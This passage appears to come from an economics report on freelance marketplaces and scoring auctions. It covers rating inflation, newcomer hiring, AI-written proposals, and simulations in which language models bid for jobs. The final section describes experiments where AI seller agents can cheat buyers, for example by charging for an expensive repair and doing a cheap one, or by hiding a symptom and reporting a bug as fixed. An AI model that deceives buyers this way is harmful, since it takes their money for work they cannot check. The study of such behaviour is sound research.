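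### Open and sealed bids

Some freelance sites let the buyer decide whether sellers can see one another's bids. Hong, Wang and Pavlou (2016) explain in *Comparing Open and Sealed Bid Auctions* that the better format depends on what sellers are unsure about.

Suppose three freelancers charge $10 an hour and estimate that a job will take 20, 30 and 40 hours, when it would take any of them 30. If each bids based on their own estimate, the first wins at $200 and loses $100. Careful freelancers will expect this and add a safety margin to a sealed bid. If bids are open, the first freelancer can see that the others expect more work, correct the estimate and add a smaller margin. But open bids also let freelancers see when competition is weak and they can safely ask for more. Sealed bids hide this, which can push prices down.

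An earlier working paper by Hong and colleagues compares 106,147 open auctions with 9,950 sealed ones on Freelancer.com, which together received about 1.8 million bids. Sealed auctions attracted more bids, but open auctions gave buyers a larger surplus. Hong and Pavlou report in a summary of the research that open auctions were also more likely to end in a contract. Counting bids is therefore a poor way to judge an auction, because extra bidders do not help much if they all add large safety margins to their prices or if none of them suits the job.

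Buyers on Freelancer.com chose the auction format themselves, and fewer than one in ten chose sealed bids. Those who did may have had unusual projects or been harder to satisfy, which could account for some of the difference. The results also provide little evidence about jobs whose cost every bidder already knows, because in those auctions sellers learn nothing about the work from seeing rivals' bids.

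### Judgement or habit

None of these studies had independent experts grade the finished work. In the estimates by Krasnokutskaya and colleagues, quality means whatever makes buyers choose a seller at a given price, so a freelancer who writes excellent code and one who writes excellent sales messages can end up in the same quality group. The researchers also assume, when simulating the loss from a price-only auction, that buyers know each seller's true quality. If buyers often misjudge it, they would lose less by taking the cheapest bid than the simulation predicts.

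Some of the evidence does suggest that buyers judged well. In Yoganarasimhan's study, they gave more weight to an average rating when it came from more jobs, which makes sense if a short record is partly luck. Buyers also distinguished among sellers with little or no history. When Krasnokutskaya and colleagues assumed that short-term sellers did not differ in unrecorded quality, their model predicted that these sellers would win 23% of projects. Allowing for such differences raised the prediction to 36%, close to the actual 38%. Buyers were evidently responding to something in the messages or samples, although the data can't show whether it predicted better work.

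Other patterns could reflect either judgement or habit. The buyers in Yoganarasimhan's study preferred sellers from developed countries even when price and rating were the same, which may reflect easier communication or prejudice. Buyers may rehire a former contractor because they have seen good work, or because it saves them from reading other bids. About half of the buyers hired someone on the first day, which left little time to investigate.

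Buyers might correct bad habits with experience, but some had much more experience than others. The median buyer in Yoganarasimhan's study had already hired through 11 auctions on the site. In the market studied by Krasnokutskaya and colleagues, fewer than 2% of buyers posted more than one project, so most never had a chance to learn from a bad choice there.

One way to test whether buyers choose by judgement or habit is to give the same job to the chosen bidder and a rejected one, then have someone grade both results without knowing who produced each. This roughly doubles the cost of the job with human freelancers. It could cost much less with AI agents, and for software, a hidden set of tests could do part of the grading. Without such a check, a marketplace that uses past buyers' choices to decide how much weight to give price will also copy those buyers' prejudices.

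## Ratings on freelance platforms: newcomers, inflated scores and AI-written proposals

Freelance buyers pay a premium for good ratings and respond to the messages sellers send with their bids. Whether a scoring rule should also give weight to ratings and messages depends on how well they predict the quality of a seller's next job. Newcomers have no ratings, most established sellers have nearly perfect ones, and a language model can now write anyone's message.

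### Hiring newcomers at random

Ordinary records are a poor guide to the cold start, because the newcomers who get hired are probably better than the rest. Pallais avoided this problem by hiring at random in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014). She invited low-paid data-entry workers on the freelance site oDesk to apply for a ten-hour job copying census records into a spreadsheet. Of the 3,767 who applied at $3 an hour or less, she hired 952. About three quarters of them had never had a job on the site.

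Pallais rated the workers from one to five on speed, accuracy, punctuality and following instructions, and matched the spread of ratings to the site's usual one. Half the workers could receive only a polite sentence with their rating. Workers in the other half who scored at least four also got a comment giving their rank in speed and accuracy and saying whether they had met the deadline and followed instructions. The table gives the share of workers who found other jobs on the site in the next two months, and their average earnings from those jobs, as reported in the 2013 draft.

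| | Not hired by Pallais | Hired, polite comment | Hired, detailed comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier jobs | 12%, $10 | 30%, $27 | About the same as with a polite comment |
| Earlier jobs | 55%, $121 | 53%, $101 | 69%, $187 |

Being hired and rated once by Pallais almost tripled newcomers' earnings. The rating seems to have caused the increase. Other employers could see at once that she had hired a worker, but they could not see the rating until nine to 11 days later. In the week when only the hiring was visible, her workers did no better than those she had not hired. They began to win more jobs as soon as their ratings appeared.

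For workers who already had a history, another ordinary rating had no measurable effect, but a detailed comment did. Among workers who scored four or five, a comment revealing a missed deadline cut later earnings by an average of $35, and a comment confirming that the worker had met the deadline raised them by $24. Employers did not visibly react to comments about speed or accuracy, perhaps because the site hid the end of the comment until they clicked on it.

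Pallais gave newcomers and experienced workers statistically indistinguishable ratings, yet without her help, newcomers were far less likely to find work. A scoring rule that treats a missing record as a bad one would put capable newcomers at a similar disadvantage. Acea's rule, which gave new contractors the other bidders' average score, fits this evidence better, at least for simple work. A first job should still be one whose failure would do the buyer little harm, since about 18% of the people Pallais hired never returned the file or logged any hours.

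### Why buyers try too few newcomers

A buyer who tries a newcomer pays for information that other buyers can then use for free. In the earlier example, where a newcomer's success rate was equally likely to be 90% or 10%, a trial was worthwhile for a buyer with at least two more jobs, assuming the newcomer kept charging 15 per attempt. But if its success is public, the newcomer can raise its price by almost 17 and still beat agent A, so it gets nearly all the benefit while the buyer bears the cost. A buyer with only one job has even less reason to try a newcomer, and more than half of the employers on oDesk only ever offered one.

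The newcomer could match A's expected surplus of 50 only by cutting its price to zero. If the buyer thought the newcomer had only a 40% chance of being the good type, the newcomer would have to pay the buyer 8 to be hired. oDesk did not allow negative wages, and Pallais argues that this kind of limit is why employers hire too few novices.

The experiment also appears to have helped the market as a whole. Pallais found that, among oDesk's 74 job categories, employment grew more and wages fell more after the experiment in those her workers were most likely to apply to. She estimates that the additional work raised workers' earnings by about $52,000 over six months. After subtracting the value of everyone's time, the net gain was more than $2,700 even under conservative assumptions. The estimate depends on the categories otherwise following similar trends, but because nobody needed the census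 spreadsheets, it doesn't include any benefit from them.

It therefore makes more sense for the marketplace to pay for trial jobs than for individual buyers to do so. A marketplace that charges commission on every later job can recover some of the cost, and it can test AI agents on tasks with known answers, so that nobody depends on the result.

### Certificates in place of a history

Tests are another way to learn about a worker with no record. *Do Microcredentials Help New Workers Enter the Market?* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2024) studied skills tests on a large freelance site, using data on 46,791 workers and 442,203 projects. The site offered more than 300 multiple-choice tests in subjects such as English and programming languages. Workers who passed could display a certificate with their score and rank among test takers.

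Kässi and Lehdonvirta compared each worker's results in the 14 days before and after a test to separate the effect of the certificate from that of learning. Few people learn a programming language in that time. An additional certificate raised the value of the projects a worker won by about 10%, or $30 per project. The number of projects rose by only 0.016 per two-week period, or one extra project for every 63 certificates. Total earnings rose by about $8 per period, from an average of $89. A second method, which matched test takers with similar workers, gave increases of about 8% in project value and $4 in earnings.

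Certificates thus do little to solve the cold-start problem, because newcomers mainly struggle to win any project at all. Still, the estimated effect on project value was larger for workers with short histories, at about 15% for those with no completed projects and 9% for those with 50. The effect also shrank as workers collected more certificates.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta report in their 2019 working paper that employers' ratings of a worker did not improve after a test. The extra earnings therefore probably came from employers' greater confidence rather than better work. Some could also have come from workers applying for more jobs after passing, which the data could not rule out because they did not include unsuccessful bids. However, leaving out the week on either side of the test gave similar estimates.

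Workers with more certificates won fewer and smaller projects than others with similar records, apparently because workers whom employers overlook have more reason to take tests. Getting a certificate still helped the average worker, so a marketplace that set its weights from simple correlations in these records would probably penalise certificates by mistake.

The tests may not predict good work well, and the site's rules made them less reliable than they could have been. Workers could hide low scores, employers never saw failed attempts, and anyone who failed could try again after one to six months. An AI agent with a 30% chance of passing on each attempt would have an 83% chance of earning a certificate within five attempts, and in a market that hides failures, buyers would see only the pass. *Do digital skill certificates help new workers enter the market?*, the OECD's summary of the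 research, suggests that stricter tests could do more for newcomers.

A test result should count most for a bidder with no history and less with each completed job. The section on search advertising gives a formula for adjusting short records that can do this. If newcomers with a certain test score succeed 75% of the time, the buyer can start them at 75% instead of the 60% average for all agents. With *n* = 10, an agent's own results outweigh the test once it has completed more than ten jobs.

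### More stars for the same work

Even a long record is of limited use if almost everyone gets top marks. In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Filippas, Horton and Golden found that average ratings had risen in five online marketplaces. Their 2020 draft reports that between 2007 and 2016, the average rating on one of them, a freelance site, rose from 3.74 to 4.85 stars, and the share of contracts with a perfect five rose from 33% to 85%.

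Ratings might have risen because freelancers improved or because the worst of them left. To test this, Filippas and colleagues built a statistical model to predict ratings from the wording of the comments employers wrote alongside them. They trained it on early comments, then applied it to later ones. Over about ten years the average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the model predicted only 4.25 from the latest comments. By this measure, about two thirds of the increase came from employers giving more stars for the same words. The true share could be higher, because written praise can become inflated too.

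Ratings rose even when employers described the work with the same word. Those who called it "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

For a while, the site also asked employers whether they would hire the freelancer again for a similar project. Neither freelancers nor other employers would see the answers. The table compares these answers with the employers' public ratings.

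| Would hire again | Share of employers | Share of these who gave more than 4.75 stars in public |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 15.7% |

Employers who were unhappy in private often gave generous public ratings, but almost none did the reverse. In June 2014 the site switched to asking for a private score from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, the average private score fell while public ratings for the same contracts rose slightly, so better work is unlikely to explain the rise.

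In March 2015 the site announced that it would publish each freelancer's average private score. It updated the average only after five new scores had come in, so freelancers could not tell who had marked them down. If employers had inflated public ratings only to avoid angering freelancers, the private scores should not have risen, but they began to rise immediately, while the tone of written comments hardly changed. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers do not want to damage a freelancer's prospects. Anonymity alone therefore won't stop employers from inflating ratings once those ratings affect who gets hired.

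### What an inflated rating is still worth

Inflated ratings are still informative, but mostly when they are low. In the table above, about 15% of employers would probably or definitely not have hired the freelancer again. The figures imply that this was true of about 5% of those who gave more than 4.75 stars and 57% of those who gave less.

A model in the draft by Filippas and colleagues helps explain the difference. Suppose half of all workers succeed 80% of the time and the other half 20%. If employers rate every success good and every failure bad, a worker whose last rating was good has a 68% chance of succeeding on the next job, and one whose last rating was bad has a 32% chance. If employers also rate half of all failures good, the chance after a good rating falls to 56%, while the chance after a bad rating stays at 32%.

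Longer records make up for much of the lost information. In the same example, with half of all failures unreported, the better workers get good ratings 90% of the time and the worse ones 60%. A buyer who looks at 25 ratings and trusts anyone with at least 20 good ones will classify about 97% of workers correctly. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) reaches a similar result for eBay. In its model, which is based on survey and sales data, 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type with a likelihood above 95%, even though the ratings are biased. Longer records are little help with newcomers, or with sellers who open new accounts to escape a bad record.

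Rating inflation also makes reputation count for less in a scoring rule that uses raw stars, even if the weights stay the same. Suppose a marketplace uses Acea's weights, 75% for price and 25% for reputation, and computes reputation as the number of stars divided by five. When ratings range from three to five stars, a bidder with the best rating can bid higher than one with the worst by 13% of the reserve price and still tie. When they range from 4.7 to five, that margin falls to 2%.

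The remedy is to convert stars into an estimated chance of success before putting them in the formula, and to update the conversion as rating standards change. Giving stars more weight instead would be risky, because a difference of 0.1 in a short record may come from one generous employer. Objective results are better than stars where they exist. Many of the workers Pallais gave five stars were in the bottom third for speed, accuracy or both.

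### Proposals that cost nothing to write

Before language models, employers could also judge a freelancer by how carefully a proposal was written. A careful proposal could be useful evidence even if it contained no good ideas, as long as good workers found it easier to write. Suppose a tailored proposal takes $2 worth of a good programmer's time and $6 worth of a weak one's, and raises the expected profit from applying by $4. Only the good programmer will write one. If a language model writes proposals for free, both will send one, and the employer can no longer tell the programmers apart by their proposals.

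Galdin and Silbert (*Making Talk Cheap*, 2025) studied this change in coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where bids in their sample ranged from $30 to $250. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal matched the job description, and used click data to measure how long the freelancer had spent on the application. In April 2023 the site introduced its own AI writing tool, and the data show which proposals came from it.

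Before language models were in wide use, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26. Employers had good reason to favor tailored proposals, because freelancers who spent more time on an application wrote more tailored proposals and were more likely to complete the job successfully.

Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, freelancers tended to have spent less time on the more tailored ones. Tailoring also stopped predicting whether the person hired would complete the job successfully. A price weight based on the earlier data would therefore greatly overvalue written proposals today.

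These findings come directly from the site's records, but they don't show who lost work as a result. To estimate that, Galdin and Silbert built a model of hiring from the earlier data and simulated the same market without written proposals, so that employers saw only bids and profile information such as ratings. They ranked workers by ability, which they inferred from workers' bidding and the effort workers put into applications. Employers in the simulation hired the top fifth of workers 19% less often and the bottom fifth 14% more often.

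Two features of the market explain this result. First, more able workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost out when competition shifted to price. If the cheapest workers had also been the best, employers could have relied on bids alone. Second, ratings and other profile information were a poor substitute for proposals, because they explained only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability. Ability in the model is an estimate, so that figure doesn't measure how well ratings predict finished work. But it suggests that relying on ratings instead of proposals would not restore what employers had lost.

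In the simulation, employers' surplus rose by less than 1%, because a 5% fall in average wages roughly offset the loss from hiring less able people. Workers' surplus fell by 4%, even though they no longer spent time writing proposals. Employers could fare worse in the long run if good workers responded by leaving the site.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also studied cover letters on Freelancer.com and found that AI writing tools had made them less informative. They found no evidence that overall hiring rates or wages had changed. This is closer to the 1.5% drop in hiring that Galdin and Silbert simulated than to their 5% drop in wages. However, the simulation removed proposals completely and left out every other effect of language models, such as faster programming. Work could also have shifted from more able to less able people without changing overall hiring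 rates or wages.

The same problem applies to written proposals on NEAR Agent Market, where agents can produce tailored text with almost no effort. Such text deserves little weight unless the buyer can check what it says, as in some auctions where AI agents submit plans as bids. A buyer could instead give the leading bidders the same small part of the job and grade the results, so that a weak agent could not pass just by writing a good proposal.

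## Language models bidding for jobs under a price-and-reputation score

A market can score bidders only on price and past results, ignoring written proposals. *Strategic Self-Improvement for Competitive Agents in AI Labour Markets* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulates such a market, AI-Work, in which language models compete for freelance jobs. A simulation can change the price weight while keeping everything else the same, which is not possible with records from real freelance sites.

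### How AI-Work runs

The standard version has four skills and runs for 100 rounds. Each round lists up to 16 jobs with budgets of about $4 to $10. An agent either bids on up to five jobs, in order of preference, or spends the round training one skill. Every agent starts with a skill of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A round of training closes a tenth of the gap to 1, so the first raises the skill to 0.46 and the second to about 0.51.

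Nobody sees these skill numbers, not even the agent they describe. Agents see their own reputation for each skill, a ranking by earnings, and the winners of recent jobs with the reputation each winner had. They normally don't see rivals' bids.

The market ranks the bidders for each job by a score that combines price and reputation, with a little random noise to represent buyers' individual tastes. The job goes to the highest-ranked bidder with room for it. An agent can hold up to three jobs per round, and if it is offered more, it keeps the ones it listed highest.

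In the main experiments, the models did not perform the jobs. Instead, the program recorded each agent's performance as its hidden skill with random variation of about 5%. AI-Work also includes two tasks that models do carry out, decoding a substitution cipher and working out a hidden order from comparisons, but these were used only for smaller checks. The main results therefore show how models set prices and when they train, not how well they do the jobs. Agents also cannot save money by doing a job carelessly, which removes one common form of moral hazard.

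### The premium for a good reputation

AI-Work's standard scoring rule is:

reputation¹⁻ʷ × (bid/budget)⁻ʷ

The price weight *w* is normally 0.4. The budget is the same for all bidders on a job, so it does not affect who wins. The scoring rule is log-linear, and at *w* = 0.5 it ranks bidders by reputation per dollar.

Two agents tie when the ratio of their prices equals the ratio of their reputations raised to the power (1 − *w*)/*w*. Suppose one agent has a reputation of 0.8 and its rival 0.5, a ratio of 1.6. At *w* = 0.4 the power is 1.5, so the agent with the higher reputation can charge about twice as much (1.6¹·⁵ ≈ 2.02) and still tie.

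| Price weight *w* | Power | Highest price the better agent can charge, as a multiple of its rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 69 |
| 0.3 | 2.33 | 3.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.05 |

The weight is easy to misread because equal changes in it can have very different effects on price. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 adds 17 percentage points to the premium, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the price multiple from 3 to 69.

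The premium also doesn't depend on what the job is worth. If reputation equals the chance of success and the buyer pays for every attempt, the buyer should compare bids by job value × success rate − price. On a job worth 100, the buyer should then pay up to 30 more for the better agent, whatever its rival charges. If the rival asks 10, the better agent can charge up to 40 under this rule and about 20 under AI-Work's. On a job worth 1,000, the limit under this rule rises to 310, while the limit under AI-Work's stays at about 20. The two rules agree only when the rival's price is about 29% of the job's value.

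The same problem arises with agents A and B from the first section, which succeed 90% and 50% of the time and charge 40 and 15. At *w* = 0.4, A's better record would let it win at up to 2.4 times B's price, but it charges 2.7 times as much, so B wins every job. At any weight below about 0.37, A wins every job. A should get the jobs worth more than 62.5 and B the rest, but no single value of *w* produces that split.

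### How quickly a reputation falls

An agent's reputation for a skill is an average of its past performance in which recent results count more. The market keeps two running totals, *r* for good performance and *s* for bad. When an agent receives a new performance score *y*, between 0 and 1, the market updates them as follows:

*r* becomes *λr* + *y*, and *s* becomes *λs* + (1 − *y*)

reputation = (*r* + *a*)/(*r* + *s* + 1)

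The forgetting factor *λ* determines how much old results count. It is normally 0.5, though it was 0.85 in some simulations. The number *a* is the average of recent scores for that skill across all agents. An agent with no record starts at this average, much like a new contractor under Acea's rule.

Suppose an agent has long performed at 0.9, and its owner then switches to a cheaper model that performs at 0.5. The market average stays at 0.5. The table shows the agent's reputation after the switch and how much more it can charge, at *w* = 0.4, than a rival that has always performed at 0.5.

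| Rounds of work since the switch | Reputation, *λ* = 0.85 | Extra price | Reputation, *λ* = 0.5 | Extra price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 121% | 0.77 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 101% | 0.63 | 43% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 84% | 0.57 | 21% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 50% | 0.51 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.57 | 21% | 0.50 | 0% |

With the longer memory, the agent can still charge 50% more than an equally good rival after five rounds of worse work.

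A short memory ends this advantage sooner but makes the score swing more when the only possible results are success and failure. After a long run of successes, one failure lowers the reputation from 0.83 to 0.50 if *λ* is 0.5, but only from 0.93 to 0.80 if *λ* is 0.85. A short memory does little harm in AI-Work because each result measures skill precisely.

Reputations in AI-Work are also unusually accurate. After any training, the market publishes a benchmark score equal to the agent's true skill and adds it to the agent's record, so an agent that nobody hires can still show that it has improved. An agent that bids but wins no jobs gets free training in the skill needed for its first-choice job.

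### Which bids won

Chiu and colleagues had eight language models bid against each other and two simple bidding programs at *w* = 0.4. The models were GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek Chat v3.1, GLM-4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. All date from 2025 and have since been superseded. The other experiments mostly used GPT-5.

GPT-OSS-120B earned the most, an average of $727 per run. Its winning bids averaged 55% of the budget, and it won 93% of the jobs it had room for. GPT-5 earned $703 with winning bids averaging 74% of the budget, and Qwen3 earned $587 with bids averaging 87%. Llama 4 Maverick never chose to train and earned $212, less than either program. Earnings varied so much between runs that the order of the leading models is uncertain, but an agent could evidently bid low and still be among the top earners.

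One reason is that agents in AI-Work pay no computing costs, so a bid at half the budget is still pure profit. A real agent that needs a larger model to do good work could not cut its price as far.

GPT-5 agents also earned more when they were told to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead. They made $634, compared with $419 and $537 under two more general prompts. Asking agents to assess themselves helped most. This fits Fradkin and Krishnan's finding that models forecast their own success poorly, since a bidder that misjudges its skill will train too little or bid for jobs it cannot win.

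### Raising the price weight

Chiu and colleagues tested the price weight in a smaller market with two skills, six possible jobs and four GPT-5 agents, two of which had the strategic instructions. They set *w* to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They told the agents in the prompt that clients consider both price and reputation but did not say how much each counts, so the agents had to infer the balance from which bids won.

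Over the last ten rounds, the strategic agents bid an average of 93% of the budget at *w* = 0.1 and 62% at *w* = 0.9. The other two agents started at 91% and cut their bids by about a quarter. Both kinds of agent therefore adjusted their bids in the right direction without seeing the formula.

At *w* = 0.3, however, the strategic agents still bid 91% of the budget, almost the same as at 0.1, although the rule allows a much smaller premium. At *w* = 0.1, an agent whose reputation is 10% better than its rival's can charge 2.4 times as much and still tie, and the prompt allowed bids above the budget. The agents probably treated the posted budget as a normal price and did not try much higher ones. A buyer who gives price little weight may therefore be relying on the posted budget to keep bids down, and agents that learn to test higher prices could exploit this.

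Buyers did best when the score gave price a moderate weight. Agents trained less and average skill fell when price counted for a lot, and agents charged more when it counted for very little. The exact value of the best weight depends on how the simulation converts performance into money, so it does not carry over to real jobs.

### Showing bids to rivals

AI-Work normally keeps bids sealed, but in an open version agents could see summaries of earlier bids. In the first ten rounds, winning bids averaged 84% of the budget when bids were open and 82% when they were sealed. By the last ten rounds, the averages had fallen to 61% for open bids and 71% for sealed ones. Agents in the open version had learned how low they needed to bid and kept undercutting one another. Open bidding also favoured buyers in the study of human freelancers by Hong and colleagues.

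Chiu and colleagues repeated the comparison in ten versions of the market, with five runs each, to see whether the result depended on the standard rules. Four of the versions use different scoring rules. One adds price and reputation together in a linear formula. The others belong to a family in which a number, *ρ*, sets how easily a low price can make up for a poor reputation:

[(1 − *w*) × reputation*ᵖ* + *w* × (budget/bid)*ᵖ*]¹ᐟ*ᵖ*, where the exponent *p* stands for *ρ*

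The standard rule is the limit as *ρ* approaches zero. For example, suppose *w* = 0.4 and an agent with a reputation of 0.8 bids 80% of the budget. To tie with it, a rival with a reputation of 0.4 must bid 44% of the budget if *ρ* = 0.5, 28% under the standard rule, and 4% if *ρ* = −0.5. When *ρ* = −0.5, an agent with a reputation below 0.34 could not match the first agent's score at any price, so the rule also works like a minimum reputation requirement.

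The table shows results for the last ten rounds, except for client utility, which is averaged over the whole run. Client utility is a stylised measure of what buyers gain after paying for the work.

| Scoring rule | Winning bid, sealed → open | Rounds spent training, sealed → open | Client utility, fixed fee → performance pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.71 → 0.64 | 14% → 21% | 0.37 → 0.68 |
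| Linear | 0.71 → 0.57 | 21% → 17% | 0.28 → 0.65 |
| *ρ* = 0.5 | 0.65 → 0.59 | 13% → 0% | 0.29 → 0.66 |
| *ρ* = −0.5 | 0.69 → 0.62 | 33% → 13% | 0.32 → 0.65 |
| All ten versions | 0.71 → 0.61 | 20% → 18% | 0.31 → 0.66 |

Winning bids fell in all ten versions, including those that changed the reputation system, the training or the amount of random noise, so the effect of open bidding on prices does not depend on one formula. Chiu and colleagues also describe a version in which a language model chooses the winner, but they report no results for it. That version is the closest match to sites where buyers use their own judgement.

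The evidence that open bidding discourages training is weaker. In the first experiments, there was less training under open bidding, which makes sense if falling prices reduce the reward for a better reputation. In the repeated tests, training fell in only five of the ten versions, and under the standard rule it rose. A longer memory for past results may help explain this, because it keeps a good reputation valuable for longer. With five runs per version, some differences could also be due to chance.

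### Paying for performance

Under the standard contract, the winner receives its full bid however badly it performs. Under performance pay, it receives its bid multiplied by its performance, so an agent that bids $8 and performs at 0.7 gets $5.60. Unlike the rule proposed by Porter and colleagues, performance pay has no penalties.

Performance pay raised client utility in every version, from an average of 0.31 to 0.66. Much of the gain probably came from lower payments instead of better work, because agents trained only slightly more often overall, in 24% of rounds compared with 19% under a fixed fee. In one version, which gave the market average more weight in each agent's reputation, agents trained less under performance pay, but client utility still rose from 0.30 to 0.67.

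Real suppliers might respond by raising their bids or avoiding jobs they are likely to do badly. They might also dispute how well they performed, which cannot happen in AI-Work because the program has exact data on each performance.

Chiu and colleagues suggest that cheap, perfect verification would make reputation unnecessary and leave agents to compete on price alone. But a buyer with time for only one attempt would still need to consider reputation, because checking the work after delivery would leave no time to hire another agent if it failed.

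### A few agents take most of the work

The owner of a successful AI agent can run many copies of it, so it can take on more jobs at once than a human freelancer can. In simulations with agents that acted at random, Chiu and colleagues raised the number of jobs each agent could hold from one to eight. When the market had few skills, earnings became much more concentrated because the agents with the best reputations could take more of the work. With more skills, concentration rose much less because different agents could specialise.

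They found a similar pattern with language models. They measured how concentrated earnings were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents earn the same and approaches 1 when one agent earns everything. With four skills, the coefficient rose from 0.50 among eight agents to 0.66 among 64, although the number of jobs grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. With 16 skills and 64 agents, it was 0.57.

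The version of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026 warns that a few agents tend to win most of the work. AI-Work may understate this risk because it trains losing bidders for free and publishes their progress. In a market where only paid jobs build a track record, agents that lose early would find it harder to catch up. Chiu and colleagues suggest giving agents with weaker reputations a better chance of being matched. Raising the price weight would also help newcomers that bid low, but it would apply to every job, including those where failure is expensive.

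### Bidding without knowing what buyers want

AI-Work's agents have to guess a single price weight that applies to every buyer. Bazaar, the Visa Research benchmark that Ahmed and colleagues used in the August 2026 tests described earlier, gives each buyer different tastes. Each of its 24 simulated customers in effect runs a scoring auction with a secret formula, choosing the offer with the highest value minus price. The customers value three product features, each available at five levels.

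One language model competes with three simple programs. Each program can supply one feature cheaply and always offers the highest level of that feature and the lowest level of the others. Each program raises its price after a win and lowers it after a loss. The model can supply all three features at moderate cost. After each auction, it sees the winning offer and price, but not the customer's values or the losing bids.

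For example, suppose a customer values the fourth level of each feature at 10. A bundle of all three is worth 30 and costs the model $83.50 to supply. A rival offers a product worth 11 for $77.80. The bundle is worth 19 more than the rival's product, so the model can win with a whole-dollar price as high as $96, which earns it $12.50. At $84 it still wins but earns only 50 cents. To do well, it must find out both which bundle the customer wants and how much more it can charge.

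Ahmed and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3, 5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, and Grok 4.1 and 4.2. Most settings had ten runs of about 79 rounds. The table compares each model's profit with the most it could have earned in each round if it had known the customer's values and its rivals' offers.

| Model and reasoning effort | Auctions won | Profit per win | Total profit | Share of best possible profit |
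|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, extra high | 68% | $2.39 | $2,976 | 32% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high (three runs) | 77% | $1.91 | $2,693 | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 78% | $1.83 | $2,614 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4, high | 76% | $1.38 | $1,936 | 23% |
| Opus 4.7, extra high | 65% | $1.26 | $1,492 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4, none | 36% | $0.40 | $266 | 3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro made less profit than Opus 4.6 because it charged too little. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 find offers customers wanted, cutting the profit it missed in lost auctions from $7,703 to $1,570. But the profit it missed by underpricing its winning offers rose from $3,054 to $5,058.

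An underpriced sale transfers money from the seller to the buyer, so a low share of the best possible profit is not always bad for the buyer. If the seller offers the wrong features, however, the buyer may have to settle for a less suitable product. Bazaar has no version in which customers publish their preferences, so it cannot measure how much a public scoring rule would improve the offers.

Using a language model to decide what to bid also costs money. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that a full run cost $186 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $890 for Opus 4.6, or about 10 and 47 cents per auction. The profits in the table exclude these costs. A simple learning program that used no language model tracked the features and profit margins that had won with each customer. It earned $1,426, outperforming six of the 11 models at their default settings.

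### When buyers' tastes change

Between rounds 31 and 40, half of Bazaar's customers swapped how much they valued two features, without telling the sellers. Ahmed and colleagues compared each model's peak win rate with these customers before the change with its win rate in the last ten rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished 3 percentage points above its earlier peak and Grok 4.1 finished 1 point above, while Opus 4.6 finished 12 points below. GPT-5.3 and Opus 4.5 had gained 46 and 40 points in the first 30 rounds, but both finished 19 points below their peaks.

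The models usually noticed within a few rounds that they were losing, but they had trouble working out why. In one run, Sonnet 4.6 had won 30 of 34 auctions for a customer by offering the same features at $85. After the customer's tastes changed, it described its first loss as an anomaly and cut its price by $1. It later concluded that its rivals had lower costs, returned to its old features at the lowest price it could afford and lost all 35 remaining auctions. With another customer, GPT-5.3 kept trying one feature at a time and never offered the combination that the customer now wanted.

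A marketplace that changes its price weight without notice could cause the same confusion. Bidders that start losing because quality now counts for more may cut their prices, which would leave them less money to do the work well.

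## Markets of language models in which buyers cannot see quality

AI-Work measures every result exactly, and a program picks the winners, so an agent that does poor work soon loses jobs. Real buyers often know less about the quality of the work. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 use language models as both buyers and sellers, and in most of them the sellers can cheat.

### Paying for a repair the buyer cannot judge

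A driver who takes a noisy engine to a garage has to trust the mechanic's diagnosis as well as the repair. Economists call such services credence goods. The same problem arises when an AI agent reports that a software bug requires a full rewrite, or hides a symptom and reports the bug as fixed.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (March 2026), Erlei and Meub had GPT-5.1 agents trade such services. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1. Four sellers compete for four buyers in each market. Each buyer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one and doesn't know which. The seller knows, and chooses between two treatments. The expensive one costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while the cheap one costs 2 and solves only a small problem. The buyer gets a value of 10 if the problem is solved and nothing if it isn't, but pays either way. A buyer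 who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

Each seller posts a whole-number price for each treatment before the buyers choose. If no rule restrains the sellers, a seller interested only in profit gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. That solves half of all problems, so at a price of *p* a buyer expects to gain:

0.5 × 10 − *p* = 5 − *p*

A buyer who can get 1.6 by staying out will pay at most 3.4, so the highest workable price is 3. Competition cannot push the price lower, because a seller charging 2 only covers its costs. At a price of 3, each buyer expects to gain 2 and the seller earns 1 per buyer.

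This outcome wastes half the possible gains. Honest treatment solves every problem at an average cost of 4, for a surplus of 6 per buyer, while giving everyone the cheap treatment yields only 3. But a seller that charged 5 and promised honest treatment could earn more by breaking its promise, so buyers have no reason to believe the promise.

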